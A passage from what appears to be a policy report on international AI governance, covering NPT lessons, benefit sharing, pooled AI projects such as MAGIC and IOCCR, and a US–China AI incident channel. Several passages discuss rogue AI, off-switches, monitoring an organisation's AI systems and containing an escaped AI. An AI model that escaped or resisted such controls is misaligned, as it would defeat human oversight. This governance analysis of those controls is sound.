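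A supplier outside the United States would help more, but the best alternatives are expensive to create. Meta plans to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, yet AI Frontiers judges that Meta's models still don't match those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

**Open-weight models**, which anyone may download, were the only option that an American order could not have switched off once users had a copy. The best of them were some months behind, so they would not have given power companies or hospitals an equivalent of Mythos 5. Users also need their own chips or a reliable host, and can't count on a developer to publish its next model. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a European government that relied on them would exchange one foreign supplier for another, although it could keep the copies it already had. These models are also hard to regulate, because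 copies can't be recalled once people have downloaded them.

A state could combine these options by using the newest model through an API and keeping a tested older model ready on its own machines. This would have kept routine services running during the June 2026 suspension. Defenders would still have lost the abilities that only Mythos 5 had, so a promise of notice or an advance licence would have mattered most to them.

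## Sharing benefits in return for restraint: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

A state that supplies chips or access to models can ask for something in return, such as a promise not to build certain AI systems. The best-known exchange of benefits for restraint is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. All but five of the world's states belonged to it when *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Gibbons, 2021) reviewed its first fifty years. The treaty has lasted long enough for researchers to study whether benefits persuade states to accept limits, and whether those benefits also help states to cheat.

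### What each side promises

The treaty divides its members into two groups. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help others to get them. All other members promise never to seek nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to cooperate on it. All members also promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

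Some of these promises are much firmer than others. Inspectors can measure how much uranium a state has, but the treaty sets no amount or deadline for the help it promises. Gibbons reports that states without nuclear weapons increasingly see the exchange as unbalanced, because the rules against proliferation have become stricter while disarmament has stalled and technical help has come slowly.

The IAEA delivers much of this help through its Technical Cooperation Programme. A government proposes a project, such as a radiotherapy clinic or the use of radiation to breed hardier crops. The agency's staff work out the details with the government, and the agency's board approves the programme. The agency then provides experts, equipment and training, and the government promises to use them only for peaceful purposes. Voluntary contributions pay for most of this help, whereas members' compulsory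 dues pay for most inspections. Power reactors usually come from foreign companies and governments under separate agreements.

Some of the help that states receive for promising not to make nuclear weapons is also useful for making them, so it may make the promise easier to break. Power reactors produce plutonium, which a state can extract from the spent fuel in a process called reprocessing. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for a bomb.

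### Does nuclear help spread the bomb?

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) examined the IAEA's assistance programme, which earlier research on nuclear assistance had left out. They found that states are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they receive help with the fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. This finding is not a reason to worry about help with medical uses such as radiotherapy. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle.

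Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, studied power reactors instead. For each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether it had a reactor and whether it began to pursue nuclear weapons a year later.

| Situation in a given year | Country-years | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
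| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

The last figure, 0.51% of 780, represents only four weapons programmes. Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which itself makes a weapons programme easier. When Miller adjusted for this, having a reactor raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40%, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Even if the 40% increase is real, it amounts to less than one additional weapons programme per 1,000 country-years, because the starting rate is so low.

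Miller ran nine versions of this analysis. Seven gave a negative effect, and none gave an effect clearly different from zero. He concedes that any effect would be hard to detect with so few cases. The data are therefore good evidence against a large effect but can't rule out a modest one. Reactors also made little difference to whether a weapons programme succeeded. Four of the nine states that had an energy programme alongside their weapons programme got the bomb, compared with three of the eight that had only a weapons programme.

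*Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019) examines a benefit that neither of these analyses measures, access to nuclear technology from supplier states. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers would help only states that joined agreements against proliferation. Gibbons used case studies of governments' decisions to argue that this persuaded states to join these agreements, above all the NPT. A later book by Gibbons describes how the United States brought in Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*. Case studies can show why officials made a decision, but they don't measure how large an effect was, and it is difficult to separate the effect of offering technology from that of other pressures on a government.

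These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the studies examined different things. Brown and Kaplow found a danger in help with the fuel cycle, which includes the steps closest to making a bomb. Miller counted only reactors whose construction had at least begun. Earlier work by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, which found that nuclear cooperation agreements make weapons programmes more likely, included more than 20 countries that signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a reactor. Gibbons studied whether states joined the treaty rather than whether they pursued weapons. A supplier could therefore accept the findings of Brown and Kaplow, Miller, and Gibbons, refuse to export enrichment and reprocessing plants, and still offer reactors to states that accept inspections.

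Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hinder the growth of developing countries' capacity to make weapons.

### Why some states kept the promise

Miller thinks that energy programmes help to restrain states in two ways. The first is by attracting scrutiny. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were pursuing nuclear weapons, analysts underestimated the weapons programme 15% of the time if the country had a power reactor built or under construction, and 52% of the time if it didn't. But they also overestimated the programme 48% of the time in countries with reactors, against 15% in the others. Analysts were about equally likely to be right in both groups, so the reactors mainly made them more suspicious. Their suspicion can still deter a state from cheating, though it may also harm honest states.

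Sharing also gives suppliers something to withhold. In 1977 Taiwan, which had a secret weapons programme, expected nuclear power to provide half of its electricity soon, and the United States controlled its fuel. At a meeting that year, most of the Taiwanese officials present said that Taiwan had to accept American demands about its nuclear programme. South Korea faced similar threats from the United States and Canada. Both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, though fuel was not the only reason, because the United States had also threatened their military protection and foreign aid.

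Sweden had planned to get plutonium for weapons from its energy programme, but it came to depend on American technology that it couldn't use for weapons without breaking with its supplier.

This leverage is useful only if suppliers are willing to use it. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s and then waived them because it had other priorities. In 2008 it pushed through an exception to the suppliers' rules for India, which has never joined the NPT. India got access to civilian nuclear trade without giving up its weapons, which makes the exchange look worse to states that gave up the option of nuclear weapons.

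A state can also take the benefits and then leave the treaty. Gibbons describes how North Korea obtained "peaceful" technology as a member, withdrew, and used the technology for weapons. Ford reports that in 2008 the United States and South Korea called on all states to end nuclear cooperation with any country that withdraws, but considers the world's efforts to deter further withdrawals almost non-existent. An AI agreement could state in advance which benefits a departing state would lose and what it must return.

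### Three ways to share the benefits of AI

Harack and colleagues also consider what each side would have to prove if a state shared AI's benefits by giving cash, lending AI-enabled machines (such as robots that build roads), or giving the machines away.

| | Cash transfers | Robots on loan | Robots handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sending state must show | What the AI companies earned | What the robots can do | What the robots can do |
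| What the receiving state must show | Possibly nothing | That it protects any technical secrets it learns | That it also keeps control of the robots and passes none on |
| What the sending state can stop | The next payment | All further work | Spare parts and software updates |

Lent robots are like a reactor that runs on imported fuel, because they provide a useful service that the supplier can end. The receiving state may dislike this for the same reason that Pakistan distrusted American locks, and it might also worry that the robots record what they see. It would be more independent if it owned the robots, but then its engineers could take them apart and copy them, or its army could use them. Harack and colleagues compare the promise not to pass the robots on with the limits that arms exporters place on resale.

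The states that share benefits and those that receive them may also want different things from the arrangement. Dennis and colleagues describe supporters who want AI to reduce poverty, or who want workers to be compensated if machines take over their jobs. Cash suits both aims. Many poorer countries rely on cheap labour to compete, so automation abroad could hurt them even if they never use AI themselves. Governments that want to develop AI on their own terms will find money less satisfying, and may see regular payments as another form of dependence. Leading states may want customers for their companies or wider acceptance of safety standards, as well as allies.

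Benefit sharing could also slow a race to build powerful AI, since a state that will get a share of the gains anyway has less reason to take risks to win. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing technology has the opposite effect in some models of AI competition, because a state that was too far behind to compete may join the race once the gap is smaller. Sharing money has a weaker effect of this kind, although a government could use it to buy chips or hire engineers.

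### How much money?

The best-known formula for sharing AI profits is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed in 2020. Under it, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The proposal includes an illustrative scale that works like income tax bands, with a company's annual profit measured against the output of the whole world economy:

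| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If world output is $100 trillion, a company that earns $200 billion in a year would pay 1% of the second $100 billion, or $1 billion. A company that earns $2 trillion would pay $9 billion on the part between $100 billion and $1 trillion and $200 billion on the rest, for a total of $209 billion. A company would therefore pay little unless AI made it richer than any company in history.

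This is a promise by companies, so states would have to turn it into a treaty and decide who gets the money and on what conditions. They would also have to agree on what counts as profit. Companies can shift profits between subsidiaries or spend them on new data centres, and Dennis and colleagues cite reports that some leading AI developers operate at a loss. A share of revenue would be easier to check and would pay out sooner, but it would take money from companies that make no profit.

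Actual commitments have been far smaller. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million, about $100 million, to AI-driven development in Africa. In 2024 the American-led Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged another $100 million for training and access to AI in developing countries. Together these commitments come to less than 30 cents for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. Both schemes fund development without requiring restraint in return, so they are closer to ordinary aid than to the NPT.

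### Could money alone buy restraint?

Cash has advantages as a reward. The receiving state can easily check that it has arrived, and the sending state reveals no technology and can pay in instalments that stop if the other side breaks its promise. But it is harder for the sending state to check whether the receiving state is secretly building the AI it promised not to build.

For example, suppose a state gets $10 billion a year to forgo an AI programme that would be worth $6 billion a year to it. Over ten years, it receives $100 billion if it is honest. If it cheats, it gets $16 billion a year until somebody notices and $6 billion a year afterwards. The state therefore gains by cheating if it can hide the programme for more than four years, even though the payment is worth much more than the programme. If the payment doubles to $20 billion, the state has to hide the programme for more than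 seven years to gain. A larger payment therefore allows more time to detect cheating, but doesn't remove the need to detect it.

The example also assumes that the state can put a price on its AI programme. A government that sees AI as essential to its survival may refuse any sum, particularly if it doubts that the payments will continue. The nuclear cases support this. The United States influenced Taiwan and South Korea through their electricity supply and their security, which mattered more to them than money. For allies that consider making their own nuclear fuel, the Carnegie Endowment (2017) suggests "buying out" the option with large packages of political, economic and military assistance. The UAE did give up enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with the United States, but it wanted a civilian nuclear industry and got one.

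In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that states should be able to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of AI. Access to chips would come much closer than cash to satisfying states that want their own AI capability. But chips, like nuclear technology, would also help a recipient to cheat, a problem that cash largely avoids. It seems sensible to combine the two, offering money to states that mainly want development and closely monitored chips to those that insist on building AI themselves.

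Neither reward is likely to tempt the United States or China, which already have the technology and would pay for most of the benefits. Smaller rewards would persuade poorer states, but few of them could build the most dangerous systems soon, so their restraint is worth less for now. The leading states would need a different reason to hold back, and the history of the NPT suggests that reciprocity could be one. According to Gibbons, when the UN asked in 1962 why states without nuclear weapons might agree to forgo them, the answers suggested that they were willing to do so if their neighbours did the same.

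## Pooling resources: from a joint defensive programme to a single project for the most powerful AI

States can also put money, chips and staff into a common AI project and own the results together. Harack and colleagues list four versions: a project for a shared public goal, a project to build defences against dangerous AI, a joint attempt to build transformative AI, and a single project allowed to do work forbidden to everyone else. Joint ownership might appeal to states that no payment could persuade to hold back from developing AI, because each would keep a share in the technology. European states already pool computing power for public goals. A single permitted project would be far harder to negotiate, because it would require the United States and China to give up their own most advanced work.

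### Europe's shared supercomputers

The European Union and more than 30 states buy and run supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. For the largest machines, the EU pays up to half the cost, and the host state or a group of states pays the rest. Each side gets computing time in proportion to its contribution, and scientists and companies can apply for some of it.

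In June 2026 the European Commission awarded up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year to EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, according to the newsletter *Sovereign Compute*. In return, EUROPA must build an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages, comply with the EU's AI Act and give the public broad access to the results. EUROPA was the only winner, so Europe has no fallback if it fails.

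These resources are modest by the standards of the leading AI companies, so the EU plans four "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. That is about four times as many as each of the sites it was setting up when the European Commission (2025) announced the plan. The Commission described the plan as "akin to a CERN for AI", referring to the physics laboratory near Geneva where European states share particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. The comparison is popular but vague, and RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five ideas behind it.

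On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory for research that is too expensive for a university and too far from the market for most investors. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* puts the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million of this over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help.

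The seven states are also considering contributing 100 million hours of processor time a year. That equals about 11,400 processors running around the clock, roughly a ninth of the number in one planned gigafactory. A consortium of the states would pool the computing time and own the laboratory, which would hire researchers and choose projects. The founders want open science but haven't yet settled the licences for results, which will determine what outsiders can reuse.

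The American suspension of Fable and Mythos in June helps to explain the interest in such projects. At the Paris summit where the seven states launched the initiative, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026).

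### Why pooling is easy to check

Members of a joint project need to know whether the others have delivered what they promised and whether the project uses these contributions for the agreed purpose. They can check both from the inside, because they sit on the board, send staff, and see the accounts and the records of who used the computers. A state that sells chips to another has to worry about what the buyer will do with them, but a member of a joint project helps decide how its chips are used.

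Pooling can also make other promises easier to check. Suppose a state has 100,000 known chips and moves 60,000 to a joint site. Inspectors then have to account for only 40,000 elsewhere. The state also can't easily take the 60,000 back for a national programme, so moving them shows that it is serious about cooperation.

Rivals have worked together on verification before. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a joint experiment from 1988 in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested seismic methods for checking a limit on underground nuclear tests. They did this while still competing to build weapons. Jointly developing tools for checking AI agreements would be a similarly modest start for rivals.

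Harack and colleagues give their favourable rating to pooling for an international goal, and they note that most earlier agreements of this kind dealt with low-stakes matters. The rating also covers only what happens inside the project. Under EuroHPC's rules, for example, France doesn't learn what Germany computes on its own machines, and it doesn't need to.

### Bengio's plan for defensive AI

A more ambitious project would build AI to protect people from other AI. Bengio's essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Journal of Democracy, 2023) defines a rogue AI as a powerful system that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a human intended them. Regulation can make such systems less likely, but some states will have weak rules, companies and armies may cut corners on safety, and terrorists will ignore the law. Bengio therefore wants a "Plan B" of building defensive AI. If a rogue AI launches millions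 of coordinated computer viruses, for example, human defenders may need the help of an AI at least as capable.

Several laboratories in different democracies would do the research. They would be non-profits, mostly publicly funded but independent of their governments, and their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards, and perhaps pool computing power and some of the funding. The laboratories would share their progress with each other but keep defensive methods secret from the public, since an attacker who knew the methods could design around them. They would share some safety techniques with all countries, including non-democracies, and pass on useful by-products such as medical applications.

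Bengio prefers several laboratories to one so that if one democracy collapses, or one laboratory accidentally creates a rogue AI, the other laboratories will have systems of similar strength. Independent groups also try different approaches, and Bengio credits this friendly competition with much of the early progress in modern AI.

Bengio's plan has led to much less than he proposed. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal, with about $30 million from philanthropists. It is developing a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and that could act as a guardrail on other systems. This is close to the research the essay called for, but LawZero is a single laboratory, and the essay proposed a network of them under a treaty. The government institutes that test AI do have a network, but they compare testing methods and don't build defences.

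So far, companies own the most useful defensive systems, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which a single American order made unavailable in June 2026. A jointly owned system would have been harder for one government to switch off, particularly if its members had kept copies in several countries.

A defensive project would be hard to keep purely defensive, however. The project's systems would have to be about as capable as the best anywhere to match a rogue AI, and they could exploit the flaws they were built to find and fix. Harack and colleagues therefore think that members would need to check much the same things as in a project for transformative AI. China would have reason to suspect a secret programme that democracies run in close contact with their security agencies, even if its founding rules limited it to defence. A narrower programme to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source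 software would cause less suspicion, because China uses that software too.

### A joint project with rivals still in the race

States could also pool resources to build transformative AI without forbidding others from doing so. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. The partnership would not include China, because Belfield considers a joint American–Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable.

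Cost is one reason to pool resources. In 2024 Belfield estimated that by 2030 a leading developer might need a data centre that draws 5 gigawatts and costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Allies could also contribute engineers, cheap electricity and the chip industry's most important factories. Their contributions give them some leverage, because they could threaten to start a project without the United States. That threat is rather weak, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection.

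Belfield considers having members decide by consensus, by simple majority, or by votes weighted by contribution, as at the World Bank. Any of these could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. Belfield therefore expects the American government to make the decisions after consulting the other members. The computers would be in the United States, guarded by its security services. Members could use the model over the internet, or licensed organisations in each country could hold copies of it.

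Belfield's model for this is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and the work, and each ally's contribution determines how much technology it gets and how early. The programme is notorious for delays and overspending. The American atomic bomb project is a more worrying precedent for allies, because Britain and Canada gave it scientists and research during the Second World War and the United States afterwards denied them access to the bomb. Any ally that joins an American AI project would want its rights to the results in writing before contributing.

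Such a project might make a race less dangerous. If it has a clear lead, it can delay a release to run more safety tests. A rival might also fear it less than a purely national project, because it would be hard to persuade several governments and companies to join a surprise attack. But the lead could tempt members to press their advantage, and China might respond by investing more. Delaying releases for safety depends on a wide lead that China accepts, which seems a lot to expect.

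Other countries could pool resources without the United States. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written days after the American government cut off Fable 5, argues that a country needs its own leading model if the best AI gives its owners a decisive advantage and the United States can't be relied on for access. In that case, Leicht dismisses cheaper substitutes as "sovereignty theatre". By this standard, the new European laboratory is a useful research project but would not end Europe's dependence. Leicht still thinks that access agreements and mutual dependence offer the best outcome, if the United States can be made to keep to them.

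### One project and a ban on the rest

The most ambitious proposals would put all work on the most powerful AI under one international body. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single institution to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people. Member states would forbid everyone else to train a model above a computation limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 20 times the proposed limit.

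MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. It would slowly build stronger ones only if it succeeded. Its early results might be narrow scientific tools, such as those for medical research, which members could share at almost no cost. More general systems would come later and would require an agreement on how to divide large profits. Companies could continue developing specialised AI, such as software that reads medical scans.

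A 2026 proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would go further by concentrating most of the world's advanced chips in a few places. It covers the use of AI as well as its development, on the grounds that states under competitive pressure would hand more and more decisions to AI even if they all had equally good models. The organisation would monitor all contact between its AI systems and the outside world. Once conditions were more stable, states would regain control over more of the chips, but only to run the organisation's models for approved purposes.

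| | Belfield's allied partnership | MAGIC | IOCCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States, democratic allies and companies | All states that sign, perhaps starting with the United States, China and a few others | All willing states, perhaps starting with France, Britain and the EU |
| Who decides | The American government, after consulting the others | No voting rule proposed | An executive that member states appoint for fixed terms and a parliament can dismiss |
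| Location of the hardware | The United States | One secure site in a neutral country, such as Singapore, or a few linked laboratories | A few monitored sites, starting with existing data centres |
| Access to results | Members, with the United States first | All members share the benefits, but only vetted researchers see the most sensitive work | Members, for approved uses, with quotas that could reflect population and need |
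| Who can halt work | The American government | MAGIC itself, if it can't show that a system is safe | The organisation, or a large enough minority of member states |
| Work by others | Allowed, at least at first | Banned above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned above a limit that falls as algorithms improve |

The allied partnership could gradually become a monopoly. Belfield suggests that, in a later phase, it absorb the remaining private and national projects and perhaps become the only buyer of the best chips. This would leave the alliance with a single project, while China would still be free to compete.

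MAGIC has no voting rule. This is a serious gap, because the United States and China would be unlikely to hand over their most advanced work without knowing who could outvote them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests permanent seats or extra decision-making power for the leading AI nations. This would make membership more attractive to them, but if a permanent seat came with a veto, either country could prevent the project from stopping work that alarmed everyone else.

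The IOCCR proposal is meant to avoid this by making it easy to stop work. Perhaps 30% of the member states could switch off a dangerous project remotely, even against the organisation's wishes. To see what difference the threshold makes, suppose there are 20 members who vote independently, each with a 60% chance of voting to halt in a real emergency and a 10% chance in a false alarm. The results are as follows.

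| Votes needed to halt work | Chance of a halt in a real emergency | Chance of a halt in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | Almost 100% | 88% |
| 6 of 20 (30%) | 99.8% | 1% |
| 11 of 20 (a majority) | 76% | Almost 0% |
| 16 of 20 (80%) | 5% | Almost 0% |

A threshold of 30% does very well in this example, but governments don't vote independently. Six close allies could agree to halt work whenever it suited them and use this power to win concessions on trade or chips. A higher threshold would protect against such a bloc, but it would make it harder to halt work in a real emergency.

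If voting failed, the IOCCR proposal would leave capable states free to act alone, in the extreme case by firing missiles at data centres. It would therefore put the data centres far from cities. The threat of attack could restrain an organisation that had fallen under one state's control, but it would also create a new way for a war to start.

### What happened with coal and steel

The IOCCR proposal models its executive on that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which shows that states can pool control over something vital. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Community's treaty in April 1951, less than six years after the Second World War. Coal and steel were then the basis of industry and armaments, and the French government hoped joint control would make another war between France and Germany practically impossible.

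The six states gave real power to the High Authority. Its nine members could not take instructions from their governments. It could fine companies that broke the rules, and it had its own income from a levy on coal and steel production. A council of national ministers had to approve some of the most important decisions, an assembly could dismiss the High Authority, and a court settled disputes. The Community was also set up quickly. France announced the idea in May 1950, and the institutions were at work by August 1952.

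But the conditions were unusually favourable. West Germany was still under Allied occupation, and the treaty replaced controls on its heavy industry with rules that applied to all six members. The United States, which protected and financed much of Western Europe, supported the plan. Today nobody has comparable influence over both the United States and China.

The High Authority was also weaker in a crisis than its formal powers suggested. When Europe had too much coal in 1959, the High Authority asked the ministers for emergency powers, including limits on production, and they refused. Governments and companies had kept their mines and steelworks, so they could resist. An AI organisation that held the chips itself would be in a stronger position, but states would probably hesitate longer before joining it.

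The Community also never tried to stop others from making steel. Britain stayed out and kept making its own, which did the six members no great harm. A single AI project has to forbid work outside it, so the closer precedent is an American plan for atomic energy.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, starting with uranium mines. The authority would also license and inspect harmless uses of atomic energy. No state would be allowed to have atomic weapons.

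The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about which step should come first. Under the Baruch Plan, other countries would open their territory to the authority, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to reveal its mines and laboratories and abandon its bomb programme while the Americans were still armed. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. The Americans feared that this would leave them with no bombs and no way to detect a secret Soviet programme.

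The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about the veto. Baruch insisted that no state should be able to use its veto in the UN Security Council to avoid punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union was usually in the minority at the UN and would not give up its main protection there. The commission approved the plan's principles at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

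Historians still argue about whether either government really wanted a deal. The Soviet bomb programme was already under way, and the United States tested two more bombs a few weeks after Baruch's speech. But even sincere negotiators would have had a problem with the order of the steps, because each proposal required one side to take the larger risk first.

MAGIC would reverse the American sequence. Hausenloy and colleagues call for an immediate restriction on advanced AI development outside the consortium, and imagine that the United States and a small group of other countries could start with national bans. The leading country would therefore give up its advantage before it knew whether the others would comply. Small matching steps might reduce this problem. For example, the United States and China could each move a tenth of their chips to the joint site, inspect the result, and continue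 only if both had moved their share. Neither would risk much in any one step, but the process would take time, and the race would continue meanwhile.

The IOCCR addresses the veto problem by letting a minority of members halt work without the consent of the great powers. But the United States and China would first have to accept switches that other countries could use to shut down their chips. The Soviet Union refused a similar loss of control in 1946.

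### Why one project is hard to verify

Members could check what happens inside MAGIC as they would in any other joint project. They would also have to know that nobody was training a forbidden model elsewhere, which would require chip tracking, inspections and a way to find hidden data centres. That amounts to regulating data centres, which Harack and colleagues rated as unverifiable in 2025 but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The favourable rating for pooling is therefore weak evidence that a single project could be verified.

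Hausenloy and colleagues are more optimistic about the checks within each country. They argue that cloud companies already track large training jobs, so governments wouldn't need new monitoring systems. But a cloud company's records are of little use if the government wants to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that ambitious treaty proposals depend on tools that aren't yet good enough, such as chips that reliably measure their own use and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

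Progress in algorithms also makes the ban harder to maintain. If the computation needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP has to fall to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> after five years to block the same abilities. That is only about twice the figure Belfield gives for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the ban would then cover many universities and small companies. Even the original limit would now cover fairly modest projects. If the processors that the seven European states may provide were H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed, they would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than three days.

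Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the limit would have to fall and that computation may become a poor measure of danger. They describe an outcome they consider desirable and set aside whether a ban is politically feasible. A state deciding whether to join would need to know whether it is, because a secret competitor would be most dangerous if it kept working while the joint project paused for safety.

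### Would one project be safer?

Supporters of a single project mainly want to end the race. A developer with a three-month lead that spends six more months on safety tests will finish three months behind. If nobody else may do the work, the project can take the six months or stop altogether. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, says MAGIC's researchers would study how to control powerful systems without being drawn into a race. The benefit depends on an effective ban on other projects, and on members not rushing the project to get new medicines or economic growth sooner.

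Critics object that the project's leaders could become more powerful than any government. Bengio supports strict rules for AI but warns that if only a few laboratories are allowed to work on the most dangerous systems, the people who control them may gain excessive power. Making the project international doesn't remove this danger. One member might gradually fill the key posts with its own people, or the staff might use the AI for their own ends.

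Supporters reply that power could become just as concentrated without a joint project, in the hands of one company or one national government. Belfield compared private, national and allied projects and judged the allied one the least prone to misuse, partly because it is harder to keep plans secret from several governments and companies. This is one researcher's judgement, and it concerns an alliance that faces competitors, not a worldwide monopoly. A joint project's designers could also divide control technically, by using chips that cannot start a large training run until several states have approved it with their own cryptographic keys.

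Such checks are useful but may weaken over time. Members would come to depend on the project for their best technology, and a government that fears losing access may not vote against the people who grant it. The IOCCR proposal limits this risk by restricting the organisation's own use of AI to a few purposes, such as safety research and defence, and by giving member states control of the off-switches. It's hard to say whether that would be enough, since no institution has ever held a comparable monopoly.

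A single project would also be a single point of failure. Bengio's network and MAGIC give opposite answers to this problem. Suppose each laboratory has an independent 5% chance of a disastrous failure. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one fails is about 23%, but the chance that all five fail is only about one in three million. Five laboratories are therefore much safer than one if the remaining laboratories can contain the damage, as Bengio hopes, but one is safer if a single failure is enough to ruin everything.

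The failures wouldn't be fully independent, since laboratories that share discoveries can also share mistakes. A single project might also have better safety than five competing ones, with a failure rate well below 5%. The choice therefore depends largely on whether good AI could stop a rogue AI that had already escaped, which nobody knows yet.

One site is easier to guard against theft than many, but a thief who gets in could take the best AI in the world. MAGIC would be cut off from the internet, divide its researchers into separate groups, and check their backgrounds and private lives. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the atomic bomb project stayed secret until the end of the war, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The American public didn't know about it, but the Soviet Union had several spies inside. Belfield considers Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist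 with British citizenship, perhaps the most important of them. Fuchs had joined the project through its British partners.

International staff make this harder, because every member wants its own people inside and each group brings its own risks. Hausenloy and colleagues would let all states join the ban and share the benefits but admit only a small number of vetted researchers to the most sensitive work. A state without researchers there would have to trust the others about what the project was doing, whereas ordinary pooling is easy to verify because members can see the work from inside.

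## Preparing for emergencies: the American–Chinese channel for AI incidents

Rivals that would never build AI together may still want to warn each other when something goes wrong. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits. The channel covers only warnings, while the catalogue's single entry for emergencies also includes detecting dangerous computations and responding to them.

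### From New York to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024 but announced no major agreements, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The official dialogue then lapsed for more than two years, which Xiao (2026) calls remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a new dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

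On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed an alert system in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, although China has long wanted to reopen that subject. China did not say at the time whether it accepted the proposal. Bessent called the channel an "incident line" and said the next step would be shared protocols for uncontrollable agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*.

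China agreed to the channel within days, during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The American rule against renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies came into force the same day. Xi said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account quoted by Rediff (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes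 that no written statement included this.

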